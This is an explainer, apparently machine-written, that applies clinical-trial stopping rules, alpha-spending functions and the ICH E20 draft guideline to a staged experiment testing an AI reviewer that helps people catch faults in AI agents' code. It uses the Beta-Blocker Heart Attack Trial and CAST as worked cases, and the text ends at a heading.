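# Clinical-trial methods for staged AI safety experiments: stopping boundaries, ordered gates, protocol changes and borderline results

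## Staged experiments, gates and repeated looks at the data

A staged experiment tests something new in steps, beginning where a failure would do little harm and moving towards the conditions of real use. Drug companies have worked this way for decades. They first give a new drug to a few people to find a tolerable dose, then to a larger group to see whether it has an effect, and only then run the large trials on which regulators base their decisions. Researchers can test oversight of AI agents the same way. AI agents are systems that carry out long tasks on their own, such as writing and running software, and oversight here means people checking their work. A new method of checking can fail without anyone noticing, so it makes sense to try it first on old material, where a missed fault harms nobody.

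A gate is a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding from the data whether an experiment stops or moves on to the next stage. A gate fires when the data meet its condition for stopping or for moving on. It matters most that the rule is fixed in advance, because people who have spent months on a method and now see promising numbers are good at finding reasons to continue. A rule they wrote before the first result came in leaves them less room to do that. The drawback is that the rule may be too strict or too lax, or may ignore something nobody expected. Much of clinical-trial statistics is working out, before the trial begins, how often a given rule will fire wrongly.

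### The example experiment

Suppose a company uses AI agents for software work and employs people to check the agents' work for faults. A team has built a second AI system, the AI reviewer, which reads the same work and points the human reviewers to suspicious places. The team plans three stages.

In Stage A, the AI reviewer works through archived tasks, each with one severe fault that the team planted. The gate to Stage B opens only if the data show, with 95% confidence, that the reviewer misses fewer than 1% of such faults. Having no misses in 299 tasks is enough to meet this requirement.

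Stage B adds human reviewers and subtler faults. The team randomly assigns each task to one of two arms. A person reviews the task with the AI reviewer's help in one arm and alone in the other. The team expects people to catch 78% of the subtle faults with help and 70% without. It needs about 630 tasks per arm and plans to analyse the data after 210, 420 and 630 tasks in each.

Stage C is limited live use, where a missed fault has consequences for the first time.

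### How 299 clean tasks open a gate

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, the claim that stands unless the data provide strong enough evidence against it. For Stage A, the null hypothesis is that the AI reviewer misses 1% or more of severe faults. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a type I error, which in Stage A would mean passing a reviewer that misses 1% or more of severe faults. Alpha is the highest chance of a type I error that a design allows, and for Stage A it is 5%.

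The number 299 is the smallest number of tasks for which a reviewer at the limit, missing exactly 1% of faults, has less than a 5% chance of catching every fault. Such a reviewer catches $n$ faults in a row with probability $0.99^n$, which is just above 5% for 298 tasks and 4.95% for 299. A reviewer that misses more than 1% would be even less likely to catch all 299.

A confidence interval expresses the same result as a range of values for the unknown quantity. The method used to calculate it captures the true value in a stated share of repeated experiments, usually 95%. After 299 clean tasks, a one-sided 95% interval for the miss rate runs from zero to just under 1%, so the result does not establish that the miss rate is zero. After only 100 clean tasks, the interval would run up to about 3%.

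The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent and resemble the faults that matter. If the team made its 299 tasks by slightly varying thirty originals, a reviewer that can handle the originals will easily pass all 299. The test then provides closer to thirty tasks' worth of evidence than 299, and no formula can correct for that.

Power is the chance that an experiment detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. In Stage A, it is the chance that a good reviewer passes. A reviewer that misses one fault in a thousand, a tenth of the limit, has only a 74% chance of completing 299 tasks without a miss. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would have to miss no more than about one in 2,800. The gate is hard for bad reviewers to pass, but it also fails a fair number of good ones. The team should know this before a single miss starts an argument about adding more tasks. Whether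 to add them is a question about how to handle indeterminate results, such as the one Anthropic faced when it decided on safeguards for its model Claude Opus 4.

### Which claim has to be proved

The team could have reversed the hypotheses in Stage A, making "the reviewer is safe" the null hypothesis, with safe meaning a miss rate of at most 1%. The experiment would then continue unless the data gave strong evidence of danger. With 299 tasks and the same alpha of 5%, the experiment would stop only after seven misses. A reviewer with a miss rate of exactly 1% produces seven or more misses about 3% of the time. It produces six or more about 8% of the time, which is above the 5% limit, so six misses would not be enough to stop the experiment.

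So the same data can lead to opposite decisions, depending on the null hypothesis. With one to six misses, the experiment stops if the null is "unsafe" and continues if it is "safe". Under either null, it continues with no misses and stops with seven or more.

A reviewer that misses 2% of severe faults, twice what the team would accept, passes Stage A about once in 420 attempts if the null hypothesis is "unsafe", but 61% of the time if the null is "safe". Both tests have an alpha of 5%, so a reader who saw only that figure would think them equally strict.

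The choice of null also determines whether a small sample makes the gate harder or easier to pass. If "unsafe" is the null, a team that tests only 50 tasks cannot pass, however well the reviewer does, and must collect more data. If "safe" is the null, the small sample makes the reviewer more likely to pass, because 50 tasks will rarely yield enough misses to reject the null. A team in a hurry would then have a reason to test less. This is the best argument for making "unsafe" the null at any gate that leads to greater exposure. Regulators take a similar approach to new drugs, placing the burden on the company to show that its drug works.

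However, a strict gate can keep a useful method out of service for months, while people go on missing faults that the method would have found. By Stage C, the reviewer has also passed two gates, and the team is mostly watching for signs that something has gone wrong. An alarm triggered by evidence of trouble suits that job, and its null hypothesis is "safe". Protection then comes from the test's power, because alpha only limits false alarms. The team has to state how bad a deterioration it wants to detect, how quickly, and with what probability, and then collect enough data to do it.

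With either choice, people often wrongly conclude that a null hypothesis is true because the test failed to reject it. For example, a reviewer that misses one of 299 faults has not been shown to be unsafe. Its miss rate could well be above or below 1%, and the gate stays shut because the team decided beforehand to keep it shut when the result was uncertain.

### What Stage B measures

Stage B compares two groups, so a count of misses is no longer enough. The null hypothesis is that help from the AI reviewer does not raise the share of faults that people catch. The usual yardstick is the Z statistic, the observed effect divided by its standard error, where the standard error is the typical size of the chance variation in that effect:

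$$Z = \frac{\hat p_{\text{aided}} - \hat p_{\text{unaided}}}{\sqrt{2\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)/n}}$$

The two terms in the numerator are the shares of faults caught in each arm, $\bar p$ is the share caught in both arms together, and $n$ is the number of tasks per arm. If the AI reviewer makes no difference, Z varies around zero and exceeds 1.96 only 2.5% of the time. This 2.5% is the alpha of Stage B, and it is one-sided because only a result in favour of the AI reviewer opens the gate to Stage C.

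The same formula gives the figure of 630 tasks per arm. With that many tasks, and about 74% of faults caught overall, the standard error is close to 2.5 percentage points. A true difference of 8 points then gives a Z of about 3.24 on average. The threshold of 1.96 is 1.28 below that average and, given its spread, Z exceeds the threshold 90% of the time. The power is therefore 90% if the data are analysed only once, at the end.

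The experiment has a 90% chance of detecting a gain only if the AI reviewer really raises the catch rate by 8 points, from 70% to 78%. If the reviewer raises it to 74%, which might still be worth having, the same experiment would detect the gain only about 35% of the time. If the team observes exactly 78% against 70%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3 to 13 points, which comfortably excludes zero but leaves the size of the gain quite uncertain.

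### Why repeated looks mislead

An interim analysis, or look, is an analysis done before the planned end of the experiment. If the AI reviewer plainly helps, the company would like to know early, and if it distracts people so that they catch fewer faults, the team should stop. But interim analyses cause problems when the team applies the ordinary significance threshold at every look.

Suppose the AI reviewer has no effect. At the first look, with 210 tasks per arm, people with help have by chance caught 157 faults and people without help 138. The difference is 9 points, with a Z of 2.03, which is over the threshold, so a team that stops here will announce a success. Had it continued, the next 420 tasks per arm might well have brought 288 faults caught with help and 299 without, leaving a final difference of just over 1 point and a Z of about 0.5. Such a drop would not be unusual, because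 early results vary widely. A team that stops the first time a result crosses the threshold risks reporting a chance difference that more data would probably have shrunk.

The increase in false positives from repeated looks does not depend on the subject of the experiment. The table gives the chance of at least one false positive when there is no real effect, the looks are evenly spaced, and the team runs a two-sided test at the 5% level at each look.

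| Number of looks | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 8.3% |
| 3 | 10.7% |
| 5 | 14.2% |
| 10 | 19.3% |
| 50 | 32% |

These figures are lower than they would be for independent tests. Three independent tests at 5% would give $1 - 0.95^3$, or 14.3%, and five would give 22.6%. But the looks share data. The third look includes all the data from the first, and the Z statistics of those two looks have a correlation of 0.58. Each extra look therefore adds less than another independent test would, but it always adds something, and with unlimited looks a false positive becomes certain. Since only a result in favour of the AI reviewer counts in Stage B, its figures are about half those in the table. Three looks at 1.96 would raise the intended 2.5% to a little over 5%.

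In a drug trial, somebody has to call a meeting and clean the data before anyone can look at the results. In an AI experiment, the results may appear on a screen after every task, which is closer to the last row of the table than to the third. Looking at the results biases the statistics only if the experimenters are ready to stop, or to declare success, whenever the number is good.

Early stopping also distorts the estimate of the effect. At 210 tasks per arm, the standard error in Stage B is about 4.3 points, so Z reaches 1.96 only if the observed difference is at least 8.4 points. If the true difference is the 8 points the team hoped for, nearly half of such experiments would stop at the first look, and the observed gain would exceed the true one in every experiment that stopped there.

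The remedy is to require stronger evidence at each look, so that the chance of a false positive across all the looks stays within alpha. A group sequential design has a few planned looks, each with its own stopping boundary. There are several ways to decide how high to set the boundaries, and the standard case for studying them is the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which tested a heart drug around 1980.

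### ICH E20, the draft international guideline

Regulators have had to decide which of these designs they will accept. *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) released for comment, is a draft guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where medicines regulators and drug companies write common rules. It defines an adaptive design as one that allows planned changes to a trial based on interim analyses of the trial's own data. "Planned" means that the protocol, the trial's written plan, sets out the possible changes before the trial starts. These changes can include stopping early, enlarging the sample, and dropping a treatment or a group of patients.

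ICH's definition excludes unplanned changes, such as an amendment that a data monitoring committee proposes after a surprising interim result. (Such a committee is an independent group that sees interim results and advises on stopping.) It also excludes changes based entirely on information from outside the trial. This second exclusion would soon affect an AI team. If a better model comes out halfway through Stage B and the team switches to it, the guideline does not cover that change.

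Only Stage B, with its three looks at the data, fits this definition of an adaptive trial. The three-stage plan as a whole is closer to what ICH calls a development programme, a series of studies with time to think in between. ICH prefers this arrangement, with few and simple adaptations in a late trial, and warns against using an adaptive design to replace the studies that should come before it. By the same reasoning, the team should not replace Stage A with a promise to watch severe misses closely during Stage B.

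According to the FDA text, the Stage B team should fix its stopping boundaries beforehand, though the exact timing of a look may shift a little. The text also advises against looking so early that a stop would leave too little information about safety or secondary questions. At 210 tasks per arm, for instance, there may be hardly any data on the rarer kinds of fault. If results come in after the look that stopped the trial, the team should report the analysis both with and without them. ICH also recommends that rules for stopping a hopeless trial be non-binding, so that a team can continue against the rule without raising the type I error, whereas a team that overrides a binding rule loses its error guarantee.

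ICH gives as much weight to who sees the interim results. People who know how a trial is going change their behaviour, often without meaning to, and no later analysis can correct for it. If human reviewers in Stage B heard that the AI reviewer was doing well, they might start to rely on it, and the second half of the experiment would then measure something different from the first. ICH therefore advises confining interim results to an independent committee. The decision that follows a look can also reveal the results. If a trial's new sample size depends on the interim effect, anyone who knows the rule can work back from the size to the effect.

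ICH cautions that interim analyses bring little benefit when participants enter a trial much faster than their outcomes become known. This may happen more often in AI experiments than in drug trials. A team could put all 1,260 tasks of Stage B through review within days, while experts are still grading the first 210 pairs, so stopping at the first interim analysis would save nothing.

The guideline gives principles but no formulas, and it appears from the public record to still be a draft. Petavy and Rerhou Rantell (2025), in *Moving towards harmonisation for (confirmatory) trials with an adaptive design*, trace it to a November 2019 concept paper. ICH released it for consultation in June 2025, and the FDA's September 2025 notice is marked "Not for implementation". The European Medicines Agency received 22 comments, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes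 to ICH E20 guideline*. Most of the groups she quotes welcomed the text, but industry bodies disliked having to justify an adaptive design at greater length than a conventional one. The European drug makers' federation wrote that "sponsors should not be constantly challenged" on this point. The federation has a case when the adaptation is only one or two standard interim analyses, and ICH itself acknowledges that a well-planned interim analysis may add minimal uncertainty.

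E20 has probably not become final. At its June 2026 assembly in Rio de Janeiro, ICH adopted one guideline, an annex on good clinical practice, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2026). *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines* (Eglovitch, 2026) lists guidelines with "good progress" from the same meeting, and E20 is not among them. At the next assembly, in Prague on 17 and 18 November 2026, ICH adopted Q1, a guideline on how long drugs keep, according to RAPS's *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon* and a news item in GMP Publishing's *ICH* coverage. The news item names Q1 "among other things", so it does not rule out that ICH adopted E20 there too.

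This matters less for a design like Stage B. Petavy and Rerhou Rantell, who spoke for the group that drafted E20, said the group agreed easily on conventional methods for early stopping. The group found it harder to agree on Bayesian methods, which combine the data with prior assumptions, and on how complicated a single trial should be.

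## The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial: stopping boundaries and alpha-spending

Propranolol is a beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart and lowers blood pressure. In the 1970s, researchers ran several trials of beta-blockers in people recovering from a heart attack, but the results were inconclusive, partly because some trials were too small. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute therefore sponsored a larger one, the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial. Its investigators randomly assigned 3,837 patients to propranolol or a placebo 5 to 21 days after their heart attack. They began enrolling patients in 1978. They planned to follow them until June 1982, for three years on average, and compare deaths from any cause in the two groups.

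The trial ended nine months early, in October 1981. After an average of 25 months, 7.2% of the patients on propranolol had died, compared with 9.8% of those on placebo, a difference of about 50 deaths. *Data and Safety Monitoring in the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial*, a case study by Friedman, DeMets and Hardy, describes the deliberations of the independent data monitoring committee that stopped the trial.

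The committee planned seven looks at the data, about six months apart, with the last at the scheduled end. At each look, it used a logrank test, which compares how fast deaths accumulate in two groups and gives a Z statistic that can be read like the one in Stage B. The committee considered several stopping boundaries and chose one by O'Brien and Fleming that was so new that the study team had only a prepublication copy of the paper (DeMets and Lan, 1994, *Interim Analysis*). This boundary starts very high and falls with each look, and for seven looks its values are 5.46, 3.86, 3.15, 2.73, 2.44, 2.23 and 2.06.

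By the second look, in October 1979, Z had already passed the ordinary threshold of 1.96. A team using that threshold would have announced a success with more than two and a half years of the trial left. The stopping boundary at that look was 3.86, so the trial continued. At the fifth look, in April 1981, Z was 2.34, still below the boundary of 2.44.

The harder question at that April meeting was whether to continue when a similar trial of another beta-blocker, timolol, had just reported 10.4% mortality on the drug against 16.2% on placebo. The committee recommended continuing. All the placebo patients were by then at least six months past their heart attack, and there was no evidence that starting a beta-blocker so late helped, so the committee did not think it was withholding a proven treatment from them. It did advise telling the investigators about the timolol results.

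At the sixth look, in October 1981, Z was 2.82 and the boundary 2.23.

Even then, the committee debated whether to stop. It calculated the conditional power, which is the chance of final success given the data so far and an assumption about the rest. The committee pessimistically assumed that propranolol would have no further effect in the remaining nine months. Success was still so likely that stopping on this ground alone would have raised the type I error from 5% to at most 5.5%. The committee also calculated how much nine more months of data would improve the mortality estimates. Figures for the first two years were nearly complete, and the standard error of third-year mortality would have fallen from 1.30 to 0.82 percentage points on placebo and from 0.79 to 0.68 on propranolol. The committee also considered that patients had been promised in the consent form that the trial would stop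 as soon as the drug was known to help.

There were also reasons to continue. Patients would take propranolol for years, but hardly anyone had yet been followed for four. The committee would also have learned more about subgroups and secondary outcomes from a longer trial, and doctors might distrust one that had stopped early. Friedman and colleagues report that the vote to stop was closely divided. Crossing the boundary settled only whether propranolol reduced deaths over the period observed, and the members disagreed about how much the other questions mattered.

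### Deriving the boundaries for three looks

Stage B has three looks, after 210, 420 and 630 tasks per arm, so each look adds a batch of equal size. Write $Z^*_1$, $Z^*_2$ and $Z^*_3$ for the Z statistics of the three batches taken separately. If the AI reviewer has no effect, these are independent and vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The Z statistic at look $k$ uses all the data so far:

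$$Z_k = \frac{Z^*_1 + \dots + Z^*_k}{\sqrt{k}}$$

Suppose the experiment stops for success as soon as $Z_k$ exceeds a boundary $c_k$. A false positive can happen at the first look, or at the second after no stop at the first, or at the third after no stop at either. These cases cannot overlap, so their probabilities add up, and the team needs the sum to equal its alpha of 2.5%:

$$P(Z_1 > c_1) + P(Z_1 \le c_1,\ Z_2 > c_2) + P(Z_1 \le c_1,\ Z_2 \le c_2,\ Z_3 > c_3) = 0.025$$

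A normal table gives only the first term. The others involve several correlated looks and require numerical integration. A two-sided trial at 5% uses the same boundaries with a plus and a minus sign. Doubling the 2.5% in this way is very slightly conservative, according to lecture slides from SISCER (2023), a summer institute in clinical statistics at the University of Washington.

The equation has three unknowns, so many different boundaries satisfy it. To pick one, the team has to decide what shape the boundary should have.

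In 1977, Pocock proposed using the same critical value at every look. A value of 1.96 would use up the whole 2.5% at the first look. Raising it to 2.289 brings the total for the three looks down to 2.5%, with the looks contributing 1.10%, 0.80% and 0.60%.

The O'Brien-Fleming boundary falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the look number, $c_k = C\sqrt{3/k}$. Solving for $C$ gives 2.004, so the boundaries at the three looks are 3.471, 2.454 and 2.004. The looks add 0.03, 0.69 and 1.78 percentage points to the false-positive rate, so a false positive at the first look is very unlikely and most of the alpha is left for the last look.

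The square root in the O'Brien-Fleming rule means that the experiment stops when the running lead reaches a fixed number of faults, here about 31. The lead is how many more faults people with help have caught than people without. With about 74% of faults caught overall, a lead of about 31 corresponds to a Z of 3.471 at 210 tasks per arm, 2.454 at 420 and 2.004 at 630. It is a gain of 15 percentage points at 210 tasks and 5 points at 630. Pocock's rule requires leads of 21, 30 and 36 faults at the same three points.

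Haybittle and Peto proposed a simpler rule in the 1970s. The team uses the same very high threshold at every interim look, then tests at the end almost as if it had never looked. The threshold is commonly a Z of 3, though DeMets and Lan give 3.5 as their example. With 3 at both interim looks and 1.96 at the end, the total type I error in Stage B is about 2.6%, and raising the final value to 1.975 brings it back to 2.5%. The rule is easy to explain to a committee, but its interim threshold does not fall as evidence accumulates. At 420 tasks it requires a lead of 39 faults, which is more than it requires at the end.

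The earlier chance lead of 157 faults to 138 at the first look would not have stopped the experiment under any of these rules. Its Z of 2.03 is just below Pocock's boundary and far below the others.

### Why the looks needed a spending function

The O'Brien-Fleming boundary assumes that the same amount of data arrives between looks. The heart trial didn't meet this assumption because its committee met on a calendar schedule, and the number of deaths between meetings varied. After the trial, critics also asked what would have happened if the committee had wanted an extra meeting, say a month after the sixth look to settle some remaining doubt. The boundary was calculated for seven looks, so it had no critical value for an eighth.

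Lan and DeMets published a solution in 1983. Instead of fixing the boundary values, the team fixes how much alpha it may have used up by each point in the experiment, and calculates each boundary when the look takes place. A point in the experiment is measured by the information fraction $t$, the share of the planned statistical information collected so far. In Stage B this is the number of graded tasks divided by the number planned, and in a survival trial it is roughly the number of deaths divided by the number expected by the end. An alpha-spending function $\alpha(t)$ starts at zero and reaches the full alpha at $t = 1$. The version that imitates O'Brien and Fleming is

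$$\alpha(t) = 2 - 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{z_{\alpha/2}}{\sqrt{t}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $z_{\alpha/2}$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\alpha/2$. The formula has a simple origin. Imagine a team that looks after every task and stops once its running lead reaches a fixed level. If there is no real effect, $\alpha(t)$ is the chance that this has happened by $t$.

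For Stage B, alpha is 0.025 and $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 2.241. The calculation then goes look by look:

- At $t = 1/3$ the function allows 0.010%. A standard normal variable exceeds 3.710 with that probability, so the first boundary is 3.710.
- At $t = 2/3$ it allows 0.605% in all. The second look may therefore spend the remaining 0.595%, counting only experiments that have not already stopped, which gives 2.511.
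- At $t = 1$ the last 1.895% is available, and the boundary is 1.993.

These are close to the original 3.471, 2.454 and 2.004. A team with a two-sided alpha of 5% might accidentally put 0.05 into the formula instead of 0.025 for each direction, and get 3.395 at the first look. Both versions have the same name, so a protocol should give the boundary values as well as the name of the function.

There is a function for Pocock's shape as well, $\alpha \ln(1 + (e-1)t)$, which has already spent 1.13% after a third of the information.

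With an alpha-spending function, the committee doesn't have to plan the number or dates of its looks in advance. Suppose the Stage B committee meets on the scheduled day and finds 300 graded tasks in each arm instead of 210. The information fraction is 0.476, the function allows a false-positive probability of 0.116%, and the boundary is about 3.05. The next boundary accounts for the probability already used, so the total stays at 2.5%.

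A team could use this freedom to schedule extra looks when the results are getting close to the boundary. DeMets and Lan cite two checks on this risk. In their own work, more than doubling the frequency of looks after a strong interim trend hardly changed the type I error, provided the spending function was smooth. Proschan and colleagues looked for the worst case and found that someone trying hard to abuse a spending function could double alpha. With the functions in common use, however, deliberate timing inflated alpha no more than could reasonably happen by accident.

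### The denominator of the information fraction

The information fraction divides the number of deaths or graded tasks so far by a forecast of the final total, and the heart trial's forecast was much too high. Its planners expected 17.46% of the placebo group and 13.75% of the propranolol group to die, after allowing for patients who would drop or switch treatment. That would be about 627 deaths among the 4,020 patients they hoped to enrol. The mortality figures at the time of stopping imply about 326, so the sixth of seven looks came at an information fraction of only 0.52 relative to the plan.

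At that fraction, the spending function above gives a boundary of at least 2.90, which the trial's Z of 2.82 would not have crossed. But patients were surviving better than expected, so the trial was not going to reach 627 deaths. At the observed rates, the total would have been about 420. With that total, the fraction is 0.78 and the boundary is about 2.3, which Z easily crosses.

The committee's boundary of 2.23 was still reasonable, because simulations by DeMets and Gail found that uneven spacing between analyses usually had little effect on the type I error of the O'Brien-Fleming boundary. The 2.90 boundary is stricter because it reserves alpha for about 200 deaths that would not have occurred before the trial ended. Still, whether the same data crossed the boundary depended on a forecast, so a team needs to settle beforehand which forecast to use and who may revise it.

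PANDA's *Group Sequential Design (GSD)*, part of an online guide to adaptive trials from the University of Sheffield, describes a Covid-19 trial that loosened its stopping threshold ten days before its interim look. The trial tested the drug VERU-111 in hospital patients, and the plan was to look once, after 150 of 300 patients, with a threshold of p = 0.003. On 29 March 2022, with 198 patients already enrolled, the sponsor cut the final size to 210. The same 150 patients now made up 71.4% of the information, so the threshold rose to p = 0.016. The result met the new threshold, and the monitoring committee recommended stopping. The FDA was not convinced by the evidence that the benefits outweighed the risks, citing among other things the small sample, the high death rate on placebo and differences between the arms in the other treatments patients received.

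The arithmetic in that trial was correct, and a sponsor can have good reasons for shrinking a trial. But a spending function protects alpha only if the interim results play no part in choosing the denominator. Outsiders find that hard to check when the denominator changes days before a look. If the Stage B team cut its plan from 630 to 450 tasks per arm just before the second look, the boundary at that look would drop from 2.51 to about 2.05. The team should fix 630 as the denominator in the protocol and let only people who have not seen results by arm propose a change.

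### The price of each boundary in Stage B

A stricter threshold at the final analysis reduces power, so the team needs a larger maximum sample to restore it. The table gives approximate sample sizes per arm for 90% power to detect the expected gain from 70% to 78%, with three evenly spaced looks. The average size takes into account experiments that stop early for success.

| Rule | Z needed at looks 1, 2 and 3 | Maximum per arm | Average per arm if the gain is 8 points |
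|---|---|---|---|
| One analysis at the end | none, none, 1.960 | 630 | 630 |
| Pocock | 2.289, 2.289, 2.289 | 725 | 455 |
| O'Brien-Fleming | 3.471, 2.454, 2.004 | 640 | 505 |
| Lan-DeMets, O'Brien-Fleming type | 3.710, 2.511, 1.993 | 635 | 510 |
| Haybittle-Peto | 3, 3, 1.975 | 635 | 525 |

Compared with a single analysis, Pocock's rule raises the maximum number of tasks by 15% and O'Brien-Fleming raises it by under 2%. If the AI reviewer is as good as the team hopes, Pocock's rule still needs the fewest tasks on average, because 39% of such experiments stop at the first look. If the AI reviewer makes no difference, the experiment nearly always runs to its end, and under Pocock's rule the team reviews almost 90 more tasks per arm than a single analysis would need. Pocock's rule therefore suits teams that are already fairly sure the AI reviewer helps.

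Under Pocock's rule, a final Z of 2.2 is not significant, although it would have been if nobody had looked at the data before the end. The maximum sample size has to grow to make up for such losses, and according to the SISCER slides, Pocock himself recommends against his procedure. In the heart trial, with seven looks, his boundary would have been 2.485 at every look, compared with 2.06 at the last look under O'Brien-Fleming.

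The Stage B team could keep its plan of 630 tasks per arm and accept the loss of power. With either O'Brien-Fleming version, power would fall from 90% to about 89.5%, which is negligible given how rough the guess of 8 points is. With Pocock's, it would fall to about 85%.

For Stage B, the O'Brien-Fleming type of spending function looks like the best choice. It loses almost no statistical power, and it can handle the inevitable delays in expert grading. It also requires stronger evidence to stop early, which is sensible here because the first participants may not resemble the later ones, a concern the heart trial's committee shared. Human reviewers need time to learn when to believe an AI reviewer's hints, so results from the first 210 tasks partly reflect people getting used to a new tool. After those tasks, the boundary of 3.710 corresponds to a gain of 16 points, twice what the team expects.

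The first look will therefore rarely stop the experiment early for benefit. Under the original O'Brien-Fleming boundary, it stops about 6% of experiments in which the true gain is 8 points, and including it saves only about 12 tasks per arm on average. The second look stops another 53%. The chance of catching harm can justify the first look, but the team needs a separate lower boundary for that.

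### When an early look is worth having

Stopping early saves only work that has not been done yet. With the O'Brien-Fleming rule and a true gain of 8 points, Stage B would need about 125 fewer tasks per arm on average than with a single analysis at the end. If each review takes a person two hours, this saves about 500 hours across both arms. That saving has to be weighed against the extra work of grading, cleaning and analysing the data three times and keeping the results from the reviewers.

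Grading delays quickly reduce this saving. Suppose that at every look, 100 tasks per arm have gone through review but are still waiting for the experts' grades. Those tasks count towards the average even if the team stops, so the average rises from about 505 to 560 and the saving roughly halves. With 200 tasks waiting, the saving almost disappears. E20 warns about this combination of fast enrolment and slow outcomes, and PANDA calls the readiness of interim data probably the biggest single consideration.

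The warning applies in full to an AI experiment if agents can produce a thousand runs overnight and people then spend weeks judging them, unless the team releases the runs for judgement in batches. If a program scores each run immediately, as it could for the planted faults in Stage A, outcomes arrive as fast as enrolment and the warning does not strictly apply. Methods made for continuous monitoring then make early looks technically easy, even after every run, but the looks are worthwhile only if the runs are expensive, since stopping a cheap overnight job saves very little. In Stage B, people do both the tasks and the grading, and both are slow. Reviewers take weeks to get through the tasks, so if the experts grade as they go, stopping at any of the looks would still save real work.

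The guideline also warns that stopping early can leave too little information about safety. According to the FDA text, some trials may have to go without interim looks, because judging safety takes a minimum number of participants and a minimum length of follow-up. The text says that rules for stopping for success should require very persuasive results, in both the size of the effect and the strength of the evidence. It adds that such rules are more common where there are compelling ethical reasons, such as when the outcome is survival.

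The heart trial met most of these conditions. It was about survival, and it had enough data for its main secondary outcomes. *A randomized trial of propranolol in patients with acute myocardial infarction* (1983) reported that 10.0% of patients on propranolol had a further non-fatal heart attack or died of coronary disease, compared with 13.0% on placebo. The trial could not settle how long patients should keep taking the drug. A later analysis of its data, *Beta-blockers after myocardial infarction* (1993), found a benefit beyond the first year only in patients whose first year had been high-risk. That division rests on what happened to patients after treatment began, which the drug itself may have influenced, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. Nine more months of follow-up would have helped somewhat, but the members who wanted four-year data would still have had it for only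 some of the patients.

Stage B has a similar problem. Suppose 5% of the tasks contain one kind of subtle fault, such as a security hole that only appears when two programs run together. At the first look, about 10 tasks in the aided arm would contain it. Even if people with help catch all 10, the one-sided 95% interval for their miss rate on such faults runs up to 26%. If they catch all 31 expected by the end, it would still run up to 9%. An overall gain of 16 points would be very good news, but the team would still know very little about the faults it may fear most in Stage C.

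The team can write a minimum into the gate, for example that Stage B may not stop for success before each arm has 30 tasks with the rare fault, or it can plant more of those faults from the start. It may also continue after crossing a boundary. This does not raise the type I error, because declining to claim success only makes false claims rarer. DeMets and Lan also describe a way to recover the alpha if a committee overrules a boundary. The statistician treats the earlier boundaries as infinitely high and recalculates the later ones, so the experiment loses little alpha for having had the option to stop.

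## The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial: stopping for harm

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and frequent extra beats are associated with a fourfold higher death rate. By the 1980s, doctors could suppress these beats with three drugs: encainide, flecainide and moricizine. Regulators had approved encainide and flecainide for serious rhythm disorders, but doctors were also giving them to patients with few or no symptoms because they believed that suppressing the extra beats would prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that belief and found that treatment increased deaths. *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, by DeMets and Friedman, describes how the data monitoring committee handled the evidence of harm.

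The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, which had also paid for the beta-blocker trial, sponsored the trial. According to the institute's description, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, it began a pilot study in 1982 with 500 patients, four drugs and a placebo. The pilot confirmed that the drugs suppressed extra beats and showed no sign of major toxicity, but it was far too small to compare death rates. The investigators planned to enrol 4,400 patients in the main trial from June 1987. Each patient first tried one or more of the drugs. Those whose extra beats fell by at least 80% were then randomly assigned either the drug that had worked or a matching placebo.

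The investigators had planned a one-sided test for benefit with an alpha of 5%. They saw no need for a test for harm, because they did not aim to prove harm and no committee would let a trial run long enough to prove it to that standard. The committee disagreed when it met in March 1987, before the first patient enrolled. It cut the alpha for benefit to 2.5%, as in a two-sided test at 5%, which lowered the power from 90% to about 85%. It also added a symmetric boundary for harm, also at 2.5%. The members did not expect to need the harm boundary, and they called it advisory because they wanted to be free to stop before the trial reached it or continue past it.

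### Three deaths against nineteen

The committee chose to review the results under coded labels to stay objective, but agreed that it could break the code at any time. In September 1988 it saw that 3 of 576 patients on "Drug X" had died suddenly, compared with 19 of 571 on "Drug Y". One of these was the placebo, but the members did not know which, so they could not tell whether the drugs were preventing or causing deaths. The 22 deaths were only about 5% of the number the planners expected by the end, and the trial was meant to test long-term use. The committee made no recommendation, left the code unbroken and planned to meet again in six months.

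Drug Y was the active treatment, and 19 deaths against 3 had already crossed the boundary for harm. However, the hospitals had been slow to report. When staff later collected the missing events, the September count became 22 against 10, which would not have crossed the boundary. If the committee had stopped the trial in September, its evidence for stopping would have weakened afterwards.

The trial's coordinating centre kept its own monthly tally, and in late January 1989 it warned the sponsor that the gap between the drug and placebo groups was widening. The committee unblinded the data in a conference call on 2 March. It asked staff to verify the treatment codes and search every hospital for unreported events, then met again on 16 and 17 April. By then, 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives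 a relative risk of 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The committee recommended stopping both drugs, and the sponsor was told the same day.

The final count, which came later, was 63 deaths or resuscitated cardiac arrests among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. Doctors revived 7 of the 63 and 1 of the 26, so 56 patients on the drugs and 25 on placebo died.

The O'Brien-Fleming type of spending function suits Stage B as a boundary for benefit because it is slow to declare success, but that can make it dangerously slow to detect harm. When events are rare and the two arms are about the same size, Z is roughly the difference between the two counts divided by the square root of their sum. That gives 3.4 for 19 against 3, and 2.1 for 22 against 10, so CAST's boundary in September 1988 must have been somewhere between these values. An O'Brien-Fleming type of boundary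 would have required a Z of almost 10 at that point. In April, encainide and flecainide had 33 arrhythmic deaths and cardiac arrests against 9 on placebo, for a Z of about 3.7, when the same function would have required nearly 6.

### The third drug

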